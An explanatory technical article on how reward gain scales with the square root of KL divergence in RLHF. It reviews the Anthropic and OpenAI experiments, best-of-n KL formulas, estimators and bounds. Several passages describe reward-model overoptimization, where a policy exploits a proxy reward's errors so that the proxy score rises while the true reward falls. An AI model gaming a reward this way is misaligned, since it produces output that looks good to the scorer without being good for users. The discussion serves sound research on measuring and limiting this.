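# How reward gain scales with KL divergence in language model alignment: the square-root pattern and its theoretical status

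## What is the square-root pattern, and what does it relate?

In language model alignment, the square-root pattern is an approximate relation between how much optimization raises a model's reward and how far it moves the model from its starting point. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). When they plotted reward against the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, they saw roughly straight lines. Later papers make different claims about the square root, treating it as a fact about some training runs, as a ceiling, or as a law.

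### Policies and rewards

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before optimization, usually one already trained on example answers. The aligned policy, π, is the model after optimization.

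Optimization needs a score to push up, and human annotators cannot score every response that training produces. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgement. Annotators look at a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The reward model, typically a language model with an output layer that emits a single number, learns to give the preferred response the higher number. The usual recipe borrows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

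P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training then minimizes the average negative logarithm of this probability over the annotators' choices, the logistic loss that *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) gives as standard. Under the formula, a reward gap of one point corresponds to a 73 percent predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of two points to 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, which is why papers report gains over a baseline rather than raw scores.

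A reward model learned from finite, noisy data only approximates what its developers want. Its score is called the proxy reward, and the score treated as the truth is called the gold reward. With human preferences, nobody observes the gold reward directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of humans so that they could compute both scores for every response. In their runs, the gold reward first rose along with the proxy, then fell while the proxy kept rising. The plain square-root pattern describes the reward being optimized, here the proxy, and the gold reward follows it only for a while.

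### Two ways to raise the reward

In reinforcement learning, the training program samples responses from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most set-ups subtract a penalty for drift, so that the quantity to maximize is

(mean reward under π) − λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

where λ is the price of drift. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the usual reason: without the penalty, a policy can wander into text that the reward model scores highly although it is poor or unnatural. How much work the penalty does varies a good deal. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and suspected that they could have left it out. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models on long reasoning problems whose answers a simple rule can check, drops the term altogether, on the ground that such a model may have to move far from where it began.

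Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy π_ref, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. Each response has some probability of being returned, so best-of-n is itself a policy and has a KL divergence from π_ref.

### Measuring drift and gain

The drift K is the average, over responses drawn from the aligned policy, of the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The reward gain G is the difference of two means. For a single prompt:

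K = KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

G = E_π[ r(y) ] − E_π_ref[ r(y) ]

Experiments average both over a set of prompts. K is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a policy keeps a fraction q of the reference policy's output, in its original proportions, and discards the rest, its divergence is ln(1/q). One nat then corresponds to keeping 37 percent of the output, four nats to 1.8 percent, and ten nats to about one part in 22,000.

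Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, and that optimization shifts the probabilities like this:

| Response | Reward | Probability under π_ref | Probability under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The mean reward goes from 0.7 to 1.3, so G = 0.6. The drift is

K = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.183 + 0 + 0.458 = 0.275 nats

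Response A contributes a negative term, because π gives it less probability than π_ref does, but the total can never fall below zero.

These probabilities exactly maximize the penalized objective at λ ≈ 1.09, and no other policy over the three responses gains more than 0.6 at the same drift. The policy's expected reward minus its penalty is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2, but it would drift by ln 5 = 1.61 nats, which reduces its objective value to 0.24. The reference policy scores higher, at 0.7, because it has zero drift and so no penalty.

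Best-of-2 on the same prompt returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, which gives a gain of 0.41 at K = 0.141 nats. Many papers would instead have calculated K with the formula ln n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.193 here. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that this formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, although the literature had commonly assumed the two were equal.

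### The pattern

The square-root pattern is the relation

G ≈ a√K

with a constant a that researchers fit separately for each set-up. Four times the KL buys twice the gain. If a run has gained one point at 4 nats, then a is 0.5, and the pattern puts two points at 16 nats and three points at 36. Put differently, the first nat brings as much reward as the seven nats between 9 and 16. Returns diminish, but on this formula they never stop, and the curve has no peak.

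The constant is measured in reward points per square root of a nat, so a larger constant for one reward model than for another may only mean that its scores have a wider spread. Gao and colleagues recentred their reward models so that the initial policy scored zero on average, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, before making comparisons. They also used d = √K as their basic variable, which turns the pattern into a straight line through the origin.

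The toy prompt follows the square-root pattern fairly well at first, then falls below it. The gain is 0.6 at a KL divergence of 0.275 nats, so quadrupling the divergence to 1.10 nats should double the gain to 1.2. The best policy at 1.10 nats gains about 1.15. The curve has to flatten because the gain cannot exceed 1.3, which comes from always answering C.

### Three claims under one formula

The weakest claim is that in particular runs, with particular models and over a particular range of K, the observed points lie near a √K curve. Bai and colleagues reported this for much, but not all, of their reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues were more guarded. Their proxy scores eventually appeared to become roughly linear in √K, but for best-of-n a straight-line fit did not work well, even though it looked right. A different curve in another experiment would narrow the scope of this claim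 without making the original measurements wrong.

An upper bound is another kind of statement:

G ≤ σ√(2K)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that their exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The value of σ depends on the reward model and the reference policy, not on the training algorithm. When the reward lies between 0 and a maximum R, the bound becomes G ≤ R√(K/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. For the toy policy, with R = 2 and K = 0.275, the bound is 0.74 and the actual gain is 0.6.

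A policy can satisfy a bound of this kind and still perform very poorly. For example, a policy that always answers B drifts by 1.20 nats, more than four times as far as the policy in the table, but gains only 0.3, half as much. Gao and colleagues pointed out more generally that a policy can change in directions unrelated to the reward, which adds to K without adding to G.

The strongest claim is a general law that optimization achieves a gain of a√K. This is false as a statement about all policies, as the policy that always answers B shows. The claim can be taken seriously only if it is restricted, for instance to the policies that one training method produces, or to the reward–KL frontier, which is the largest gain that any policy can reach at each K. The frontier depends on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy, and the flattening in the toy example suggests that whether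 it follows a√K will vary with that distribution.

Papers mix these claims, sometimes within a page. Bai and colleagues reported the regularity, guessed that the line might be an upper bound, and proposed using it for prediction, though they labelled the last two as conjecture. Mroueh introduces his inequality as an experimental observation, although the experiments had produced curves, not an inequality. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the optimal policy's gain and state that it disproves the √KL scaling, while noting in the same sentence that earlier work had proved the scaling as an upper bound. An exact expression can refute the general law, but it doesn't refute a proved bound or affect the validity of Bai and colleagues' measurements.

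Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the square root as an established empirical scaling law for the early part of the gold-reward curve and try to explain it. In their model, where responses have independent, normally distributed rewards and there is enough preference data, they prove the square-root upper bound and construct policies that reach it up to a constant factor. The largest achievable gain in that model therefore follows the same square-root pattern as the empirical law. The result doesn't show how closely the model resembles a real reward distribution.

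### What the relation would let a developer predict

Drift from the original model has drawbacks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the KL divergence as a stand-in for how much of the original model's general capability survives alignment, and when the reward is an imperfect proxy, more drift also leaves more room to exploit the proxy's errors. With a formula linking G to K, a developer could estimate, before an expensive run, roughly what reward to expect and how far the model would have to move to get it.

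If the general law held, one could forecast reward by fitting the coefficient a on a short run and extrapolating. Bai and colleagues suggested this use. They also noted that their lines for models of different sizes looked roughly parallel, so one could estimate a large model's final score from its score before training and the slope measured on a small model. The slope would have to come from the same method, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable improvement, and they warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

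Rearranging the upper bound gives the minimum KL divergence needed for a desired gain, K ≥ G²/(2σ²). With σ = 1, a gain of three points requires at least 4.5 nats, whatever the algorithm. The run described earlier, with its slope of 0.5, would need 36 nats for the same gain. A better algorithm might avoid part of that difference, but part may exist because the bound is loose, and no algorithm could remove that part. The square-root pattern alone is not enough to determine how large each part is.

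## Which experiments showed the pattern?

Most citations of the square-root pattern trace back to two sets of experiments from 2022, published by Anthropic in April and OpenAI in October. Anthropic's researchers reported that reward increased linearly with √K. OpenAI's researchers saw a similar pattern but couldn't fit it to their satisfaction, and some later citations leave out that reservation.

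### The Anthropic training runs

Bai and colleagues found the relation while testing how far they could train a policy before it began to exploit errors in its reward model. They split about 140,000 human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against the first reward model only and used the second to score its responses, so a growing gap between the two models' scores indicated overfitting.

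The experiments covered seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. In every run, the reference policy was a "context-distilled" model, trained to respond as if a prompt of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues came before every conversation.

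The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. K typically stayed below 100 nats, so the small penalty for drift lowered the reward by less than about 0.1 points. The training prompts included 137,000 from the comparison data and 369,000 that a language model wrote to imitate them. The researchers capped responses at 32 tokens in the robustness runs and at 128 tokens in the rest of their work.

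They estimated the KL divergence K from the policy's responses during training. They measured reward as the reward model's score minus its average score on several thousand held-out samples.

The scores rose roughly linearly when plotted against √K. The lines were roughly parallel across policy sizes when the same reward models were used to train and evaluate all the policies. Bai and colleagues wrote that they saw the linear stretch in all their reinforcement learning runs. They placed it in the early phase of training in one caption and across much of training in their list of contributions, but neither description specifies an interval in nats. K typically stayed below 100, so most runs stayed below √K = 10. Their discussion of the relation gives no fitted slope or measure of fit, so the evidence is visual.

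The lines were clearest with the 52-billion-parameter reward model. Small policies were harder to train stably, and the researchers had to cut some runs short. They thought this was probably because almost all the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model gave erratic scores to text from much smaller models, which was unlike the text it was trained on.

Another departure appeared when small policies were trained against equally small reward models. The 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave these policies low scores. This isn't a failure of the square-root pattern in the sense used here, because the plotted scores no longer came from the reward model used in training. The scores from the two half-data reward models also diverged, though later and less sharply in the case the researchers highlighted. They agreed closely up to about 150,000 training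 samples, after which the model used for training gave the higher scores.

Bai and colleagues explained the linear relation between reward and √K with an argument about small changes to a policy, and they took the fit as a sign that most of their training had stayed within the range where that argument applies. They also conjectured that while the relation holds, training might only be concentrating the model on behaviours it already had, and that a departure from it might mark the learning of new skills. They called the underlying question subtle and perhaps ill-defined.

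### An older curve in different coordinates

The same researchers noticed a similar scaling in data from two years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had trained a reward model on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts and optimized a policy against it with PPO. They also took measurements without any training, drawing N summaries for each post and plotting the mean reward of the top k against ln(N/k), the KL divergence that comes from keeping a fraction k/N of the output.

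Bai and colleagues saw the square-root scaling in the results of Stiennon and colleagues, who had not plotted reward against √K. In the older data, the curve came from selection from a fixed model. If selection gives roughly the same shape as reinforcement learning, the shape can't depend entirely on the details of PPO. Bai and colleagues suggested that their own training might change the policy in much the same way as selection.

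### The OpenAI experiments

In place of human annotators, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. It came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, which had trained language models to follow instructions. For each pair of responses, the researchers always picked the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They had also tried drawing the winner at random, with probabilities based on the scores, but this gave noisier results.

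The researchers produced 100,000 comparisons in this way, kept 10,000 for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They excluded two even smaller proxies that did little better than guessing. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters that had first been trained on human-written answers to instructions. The researchers optimized this policy against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n. In all but one experiment, PPO ran without a penalty for drift from the reference policy.

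The two teams also varied different things. Gao and colleagues noted that the Anthropic team had scaled policies and reward models together, whereas their own experiments held the policy fixed. The Anthropic team did scale both together in one of its two sets of experiments, but in the other, all the policies shared one large reward model.

When Gao and colleagues defined d = √K for the horizontal axis, they cited Bai and colleagues' small-change argument, so the two groups didn't choose √K independently.

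For best-of-n, the researchers calculated K from n with the standard formula, ln n − (n−1)/n. They measured the reward with an estimator that Nakano and colleagues had published in 2021 with WebGPT, a question-answering model that uses a web browser. A naive measurement would draw n responses over and over and average the winners' scores. The estimator instead takes one large pool of N responses to a prompt and averages over every possible subset of size n. If the pool is sorted by proxy score from lowest to highest, the response at rank i wins a random subset with probability

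C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's score by this probability gives the estimate. With a pool of four responses that score 0, 1, 2 and 3, there are six possible pairs, and the average score of the better response in a pair is 14/6, or about 2.33. The method wastes few samples, but all the points on a curve come from the same pools. Their errors therefore move together, and the curve can look smoother than separate measurements would.

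Averaging over prompts smooths it further. For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues published the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy. Some of these answers are below, with K calculated from the standard formula.

| n | K (nats) | √K | Selected answer | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 |
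| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | A sponge | 0.23 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | A tornado | 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 7.01 | 2.65 | A bore hole | 0.90 |
| 30,000 | 9.31 | 3.05 | A pothole | 0.95 |

The proxy score rises in steps because it changes only when a new response beats the current best. The sponge, which is the right answer, is no longer selected by n = 30. Between n = 100 and n = 3,000, the divergence nearly doubles but the proxy score barely changes. The average over many prompts can follow a √K curve even if no single prompt does.

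### What the OpenAI team found for the proxy score

The best-known results of these experiments are two formulas for the gold score, one for each optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They did not find a comparably successful formula for the proxy score.

For best-of-n, a straight line through the origin, α√K, "did not work well" because the measured scores were slightly concave. The researchers also tried the formulas that had worked for the gold scores. In the case of best-of-n this was

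α√K − βK

with a much smaller β for the proxy than for the gold score. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which was encouraging. But when the researchers extended their fits to higher KL divergences, the predictions came out too low, for best-of-n and reinforcement learning alike. A formula of this kind must eventually turn downwards, since K grows faster than √K, and the proxy scores went on rising. Both appeared to end up growing roughly linearly in √K.

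Gao and colleagues described their proxy scores as similar to Bai and colleagues' line and approximately linear, except for a bend at low KL and occasional outliers among the smallest reward models and data sets. They listed the functional form of the proxy score as an open problem, because the scores seemed to have a large linear component but varied too much around it for a linear regression to extrapolate well.

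An early bend matters because a curve can be straight in √K without being proportional to √K. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain beyond the bend is 0.4 + 0.5√K, which gives 1.4 at 4 nats and 2.4 at 16 nats. Quadrupling the divergence then raises the gain by 71 percent, but if the gain were proportional to √K, it would rise by 100 percent. Plotted against √K, the curve beyond the bend would still be a straight line. The difference is easy to miss because Bai and colleagues described their relation as approximately linear, while their argument for it implies proportionality.

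Gao and colleagues weren't entirely consistent about it either. In a passage on how noise in the proxy lowers the gold score, they assumed that the proxy scores were roughly linear in √K and used the slope to interpret one of their gold-score coefficients. That passage makes the finding look firmer than the failed fits do.

The proxy curve depends on how the policy is trained, even when the reward model and reference policy stay the same, and this limits what the slope can mean. In the experiment that included a penalty for drift, PPO reached a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence than it did without the penalty, but the gold score showed no measurable benefit. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

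They also observed that without a penalty, K grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps. √K was then roughly proportional to the number of steps, so a score linear in √K would rise by about the same amount with each step. In such a run, the square-root pattern is hard to distinguish from steady progress by the optimizer. Best-of-n offers a separate check because its K depends only on n, and the researchers reported that a straight line fitted badly specifically for best-of-n.

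All of these experiments used one family of models and one collection of prompts. Gao and colleagues mentioned visually similar results with the WebGPT setup and named other environments as the first thing future work should test.

### How later papers restate the finding

By 2026 the observation had become tidier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that experiments had found

G ≈ √(σK)

for a constant σ, and cite Gao and colleagues for it. (This σ sits inside the root, so it is the square of the slope a, not the standard deviation that appears in the bound G ≤ σ√(2K).) The formula makes the gain proportional to √K from the origin onwards, which is the fit that failed for best-of-n. It has no bend at low KL.

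Monteiro Paes and colleagues also apply the formula to a policy that neither Gao's nor Bai's team measured. Their G and K are those of the exponentially tilted policy, which exactly maximizes reward minus λ times KL. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with λ = 0 in nearly all their experiments, and with λ = 0 the maximizer puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. They plotted checkpoints from training toward that maximizer, and these are not guaranteed to be exponentially tilted policies for some other value of λ. The same is largely true of Bai and colleagues' runs, which used an almost negligible penalty. Best-of-n is also a different policy, though it may come close to the tilted policy in practice.

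Monteiro Paes and colleagues' disproof of the √K scaling also doesn't contradict the 2022 measurements, because those were of PPO checkpoints and best-of-n, not of the optimal policy. Elsewhere they credit the two 2022 papers, along with Mroueh's proof, with providing a square-root upper bound. But Bai and colleagues had only guessed at one, and Gao and colleagues had fitted curves.

Aouad and colleagues instead credit Gao and colleagues with finding a square root in the early part of the gold-reward curve. This is a fair reading of the best-of-n results, since α√K − βK is close to α√K when K is small. It fits the reinforcement learning results less well, because their formula is infinitely steep at the origin, where Gao and colleagues noted that it probably doesn't hold. Aouad and colleagues also apply the square root to the gold score, whereas Bai and colleagues had reported it for the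 proxy score.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the OpenAI design with newer and larger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For training, they drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts, enough to test best-of-n up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

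Their main test, however, was whether the peak gold reward grows as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. They varied M and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach at any n. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variance and a curve in ln M explained 99.0 percent. The two are hard to separate because ln M only ranges from 6.4 to 12.6, where a square root is nearly a straight line. For the two larger proxies, also with noiseless labels, statistical tests did favour √(ln M). Because the test uses only the best value over all n, it provides little information about the shape of the curve in K before the peak.

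## How is the KL divergence measured, and can the measurement distort the curve?

Calculating K exactly would require a term for every response the model could give, which is far too many. For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate K from n with a formula. In reinforcement learning, they estimate it from sampled responses. The formula can overstate K, in some cases without limit, and the sampled estimates can be so noisy that they come out negative. Both errors move points sideways on a plot of reward against √K, which can change the shape of the curve.

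### Where the best-of-n formula comes from

For a given prompt, let u be the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores no higher than a particular response. If no two responses tie and each one is very improbable, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a response drawn from π_ref. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the largest u. The largest value is below u only if all n values are, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·u^(n−1). A single draw has density 1, so n·u^(n−1) is the ratio π/π_ref. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same ratio in terms of the reward's cumulative distribution.

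K is the average logarithm of this ratio under the aligned policy:

K = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln( n·u^(n−1) ) du = ln n + (n−1)·E[ln u] = ln n − (n−1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n when u is the largest of n draws. The result doesn't depend on the model or the reward, so under these assumptions one can calculate the KL values on the horizontal axis from n alone, without measuring them.

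| n | K from the formula (nats) | √K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |

For large n, the best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of about ln n − 1 nats. A policy that keeps exactly the top 1/n of outputs by reward has a divergence of ln n nats. Best-of-n diverges less because the sample it selects sometimes ranks below the top 1/n.

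### Why it is only an upper bound

A real model has a finite set of responses, and some of them can be quite probable. Beirami and colleagues derived the exact probability that best-of-n returns a response y:

π(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the probability that a draw from π_ref scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. They proved that the resulting divergence never exceeds the formula's value. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At n = 10, the true K is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. The true value can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the divergence of a policy that always returns the better output, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

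The gap is small when the model rarely gives the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two draws from π_ref are identical. For n = 1,000, the gap is therefore guaranteed to be below 0.1 nats if that probability is under about 5 in 100 million. Long free-form answers can easily meet this condition, but short factual ones often can't. When Google's Gemma 9B model was given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", for example, the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20.

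In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence K levels off at ln(1/ε) once the number of samples n is much larger than 1/ε, where ε is the reference probability of the best response. K can also stall before it reaches that level. In one constructed example, there are five responses. The best has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n mostly returns the second-best response, and K is 1.4 nats. At n = 1,000, K is still only 1.8 nats, while the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives 5.9. K rises steeply only when n approaches 10,000 and the best response starts to appear in the samples.

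As a replacement, Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimator that uses the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-n actually selected. With s = (1−ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws all miss that response, the estimate is

s · [ ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1−s) · ln( (1−s)/ε )

The estimate reduces to the old formula when nε is tiny (s close to 1) and becomes ln(1/ε) when nε is large (s close to 0). In their numerical examples it followed the true divergence closely, though individual estimates can vary widely when the selected response is sometimes rare and sometimes common. They conjecture, without proof, that the estimate's average is never below the true K, and they found no counterexample in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

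### Mroueh's proof and the condition for equality

Mroueh derived the same upper bound in a way that also covers tied rewards, using exponential random variables instead of uniform ones. Applying a suitable non-decreasing function T to a standard exponential variable E can produce any reward distribution. Because T preserves order, applying it to the largest of n exponentials, E⁽ⁿ⁾, gives the reward of the best of n responses. This is Rényi's representation of order statistics.

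The divergence between E⁽ⁿ⁾ and E is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n. By the data processing inequality, passing two random variables through the same function or random procedure cannot increase the divergence between them. Mroueh applies this twice, first from exponentials to rewards and then from rewards to responses, so the same value is an upper bound on the divergence between the two policies. The second step assumes that one random procedure can turn rewards back into responses for both policies, which holds if best-of-n breaks ties at random.

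The formula is exact only if neither step loses information. Mroueh proves that it is exact when the response space is infinite, every response has a different reward, and the reward's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so the formula is at best a close approximation for it.

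### A pass/fail example

Ties do the most damage when the reward only records whether an answer passes a check. Suppose that 10 percent of the reference policy's answers to a prompt pass, and that best-of-n chooses at random among the passing answers, or among all n if none passes. The selected answer passes with probability p = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Selection doesn't change the relative probabilities of the passing answers, nor those of the failing ones, so the only drift is in the pass rate:

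K = p · ln(p/0.1) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/0.9)

| n | Pass rate | True K (nats) | True √K | √K from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 81% | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 2.30 | 1.52 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.30 | 1.52 | 2.43 |

The true K can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, but the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. The policy has practically stopped changing between those two points, yet a plot based on the formula shows a long plateau, as if the policy were drifting further without gaining reward. The plot also puts the first point at more than twice its true √K.

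The unmodified estimator based on ε also fails here, because Beirami and colleagues assumed that no two responses share a reward. There may be millions of different passing answers, each with a tiny probability, and the estimate is then again 3.62. If ε is instead the total probability of all passing answers, 0.1, the same expression gives 2.30.

Drawing answers until one passes, instead of drawing a fixed number, avoids the problem. This policy's divergence is ln(1/q), where q is the pass rate, and Beirami and colleagues showed that the number of attempts alone is enough to estimate it without bias. If the first pass comes on attempt M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), or zero if M = 1. Over a set of prompts, the ceiling on K is the average of ln(1/q). If half the prompts have a 50 percent pass rate and half have a 1 percent pass rate, the ceiling is 2.65 nats.

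### Estimating KL during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no counterpart to n, so the training program has to estimate K by sampling M responses from the current policy and averaging ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over them. The average is correct in expectation, but single values vary a lot and can be negative. In the three-response example from the first section, the log ratios are −0.92, 0 and 0.92, and one draw in five gives −0.92. Under the policy, their mean is 0.275, the true K, and their standard deviation is 0.72.

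The noise matters most near the origin. For small changes to a policy, the variance of the log ratio is about 2K. With 256 samples, the standard error is then about 0.09 at K = 1, which is tolerable, but at K = 0.01 it is 0.009, almost as large as K itself. Negative estimates can't be plotted on a √K axis, and the square root of a noisy positive estimate is too low on average. An apparent bend at very low KL, or an unusually steep start, may therefore come from the estimator unless the researchers averaged over many samples.

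A popular remedy, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages zero, so the estimate remains unbiased, and the sum can't be negative. In the three-response example, it cuts the standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.21. However, the ratio π_ref/π becomes very large for a response that training has made very unlikely. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the correction does not guarantee a lower variance than the plain average, and they found cases where the variance appeared unbounded.

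Amini and colleagues' own estimator works token by token, since a response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. At each position in a sampled response, they calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token, instead of using only the token that was drawn, and add up the results. This estimate is unbiased, never negative, and never has a higher variance than the plain average. They tested it on GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to write positive film reviews, and its estimates were the most stable of the methods they compared. When they also used the approach for the gradient of the KL penalty, the trained models were more often among those with the best combinations of reward and KL.

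Because KL is summed over tokens, a KL value means little unless it is labelled as per response or per token. The K in the square-root pattern is the divergence of whole responses, but some training code reports the average per token. Suppose a policy writes 100 tokens at 0.10 nats each, so K is 10 nats. If further training leads it to write 300 tokens at 0.05 nats each, the per-token figure halves but K rises to 15 nats. Dividing by length only rescales the axis when length is constant, but when responses get longer during training, it compresses the later part of the curve and makes reward seem to rise faster with K than it does.

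### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws N responses, but it picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). As λ approaches zero it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as N grows with λ fixed it approaches the exponentially tilted policy. For rewards between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues proved the bound

K ≤ ln( N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−R/λ)) )

In the best-of-n limit, the bound becomes ln N, which is almost one nat looser than the usual formula. The bound also depends on the reward only through its range. If R/λ = 12, it rises towards 12 nats as N grows, no matter how common high-scoring responses are.

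Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, use the selection probabilities themselves. If the N candidates in a pool have selection probabilities w₁, …, w_N, the estimate is

D = w₁·ln(N·w₁) + … + w_N·ln(N·w_N)

The upper estimate of K is zero if all N candidates in a pool are equally likely to win and ln N if one is certain to win. Its average over pools is provably never below the true K of soft best-of-n, and it exceeds the tilted policy's divergence by less than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggests that the largest excess may be nearer 0.15 nats. In the settings tested, averaging over 16 pools gave a reliable upper estimate, and 64 pools tracked the expected value very closely. There is also a lower estimate, so researchers can bracket K from both sides.

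In the pass/fail example with N = 100 and R/λ = 12, the bound of Aminian and colleagues is 4.60 nats. A typical pool has about ten passing answers that share nearly all the selection probability, so D is roughly ln 10. The average of D is about 2.35 nats, and the true value is 2.30. For ordinary best-of-n without ties, however, D is always ln N, and the old formula is tighter.

### Which published curves are affected

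The error affects best-of-n curves that use a K calculated from n. The most prominent are Gao and colleagues' curves for both the proxy and the gold reward. Beirami and colleagues list three other groups that plotted trade-off curves this way. The reinforcement learning curves from 2022 don't depend on the formula.

The formula never understates K, so the published best-of-n points are either correctly placed or too far to the right. Any overstatement makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is, so correcting it would strengthen Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL for the same improvement. When the overstatement grows with n, it also stretches the right-hand end of the curve, so a straight line in √K would look concave.

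Gao and colleagues found slightly concave proxy scores for best-of-n, but the formula is probably not the main reason. Their model wrote free-form answers to a broad range of instructions. For the riddle about holes and water, the winners at large n were full sentences that the model was unlikely to write twice. The proxy scores were also continuous, so exact ties between different answers should have been rare. The formula should therefore be nearly accurate here. It is much less reliable for short answers and pass/fail checks, where a flat stretch at high K may involve no drift at all.

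## Why would the gain grow with the square root of KL?

The square-root pattern has two main explanations. According to Bai and colleagues, almost any optimization produces it while the policy has changed only a little. The other explanation covers changes of any size, but it assumes that rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution and that the aligned policy has the highest expected reward possible at its KL divergence.

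### A small step away from the reference policy

The KL divergence K is zero at the reference policy and positive everywhere else. Near such a minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the distance. The mean reward should change in direct proportion to the distance. Bai and colleagues reasoned that nobody had optimized the initial policy for this reward, so there was no reason for it to sit at a peak or a trough. If both hold, the reward gain G is proportional to √K.

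In symbols, let θ be the change in the model's weights since the start of training. For small θ,

K ≈ ½ θᵀFθ and G ≈ gᵀθ

where g is the gradient of the mean reward and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the response probabilities. If training moves a distance s in a fixed direction v, then θ = sv, and eliminating s gives

G ≈ ( gᵀv / √(vᵀFv) ) · √(2K)

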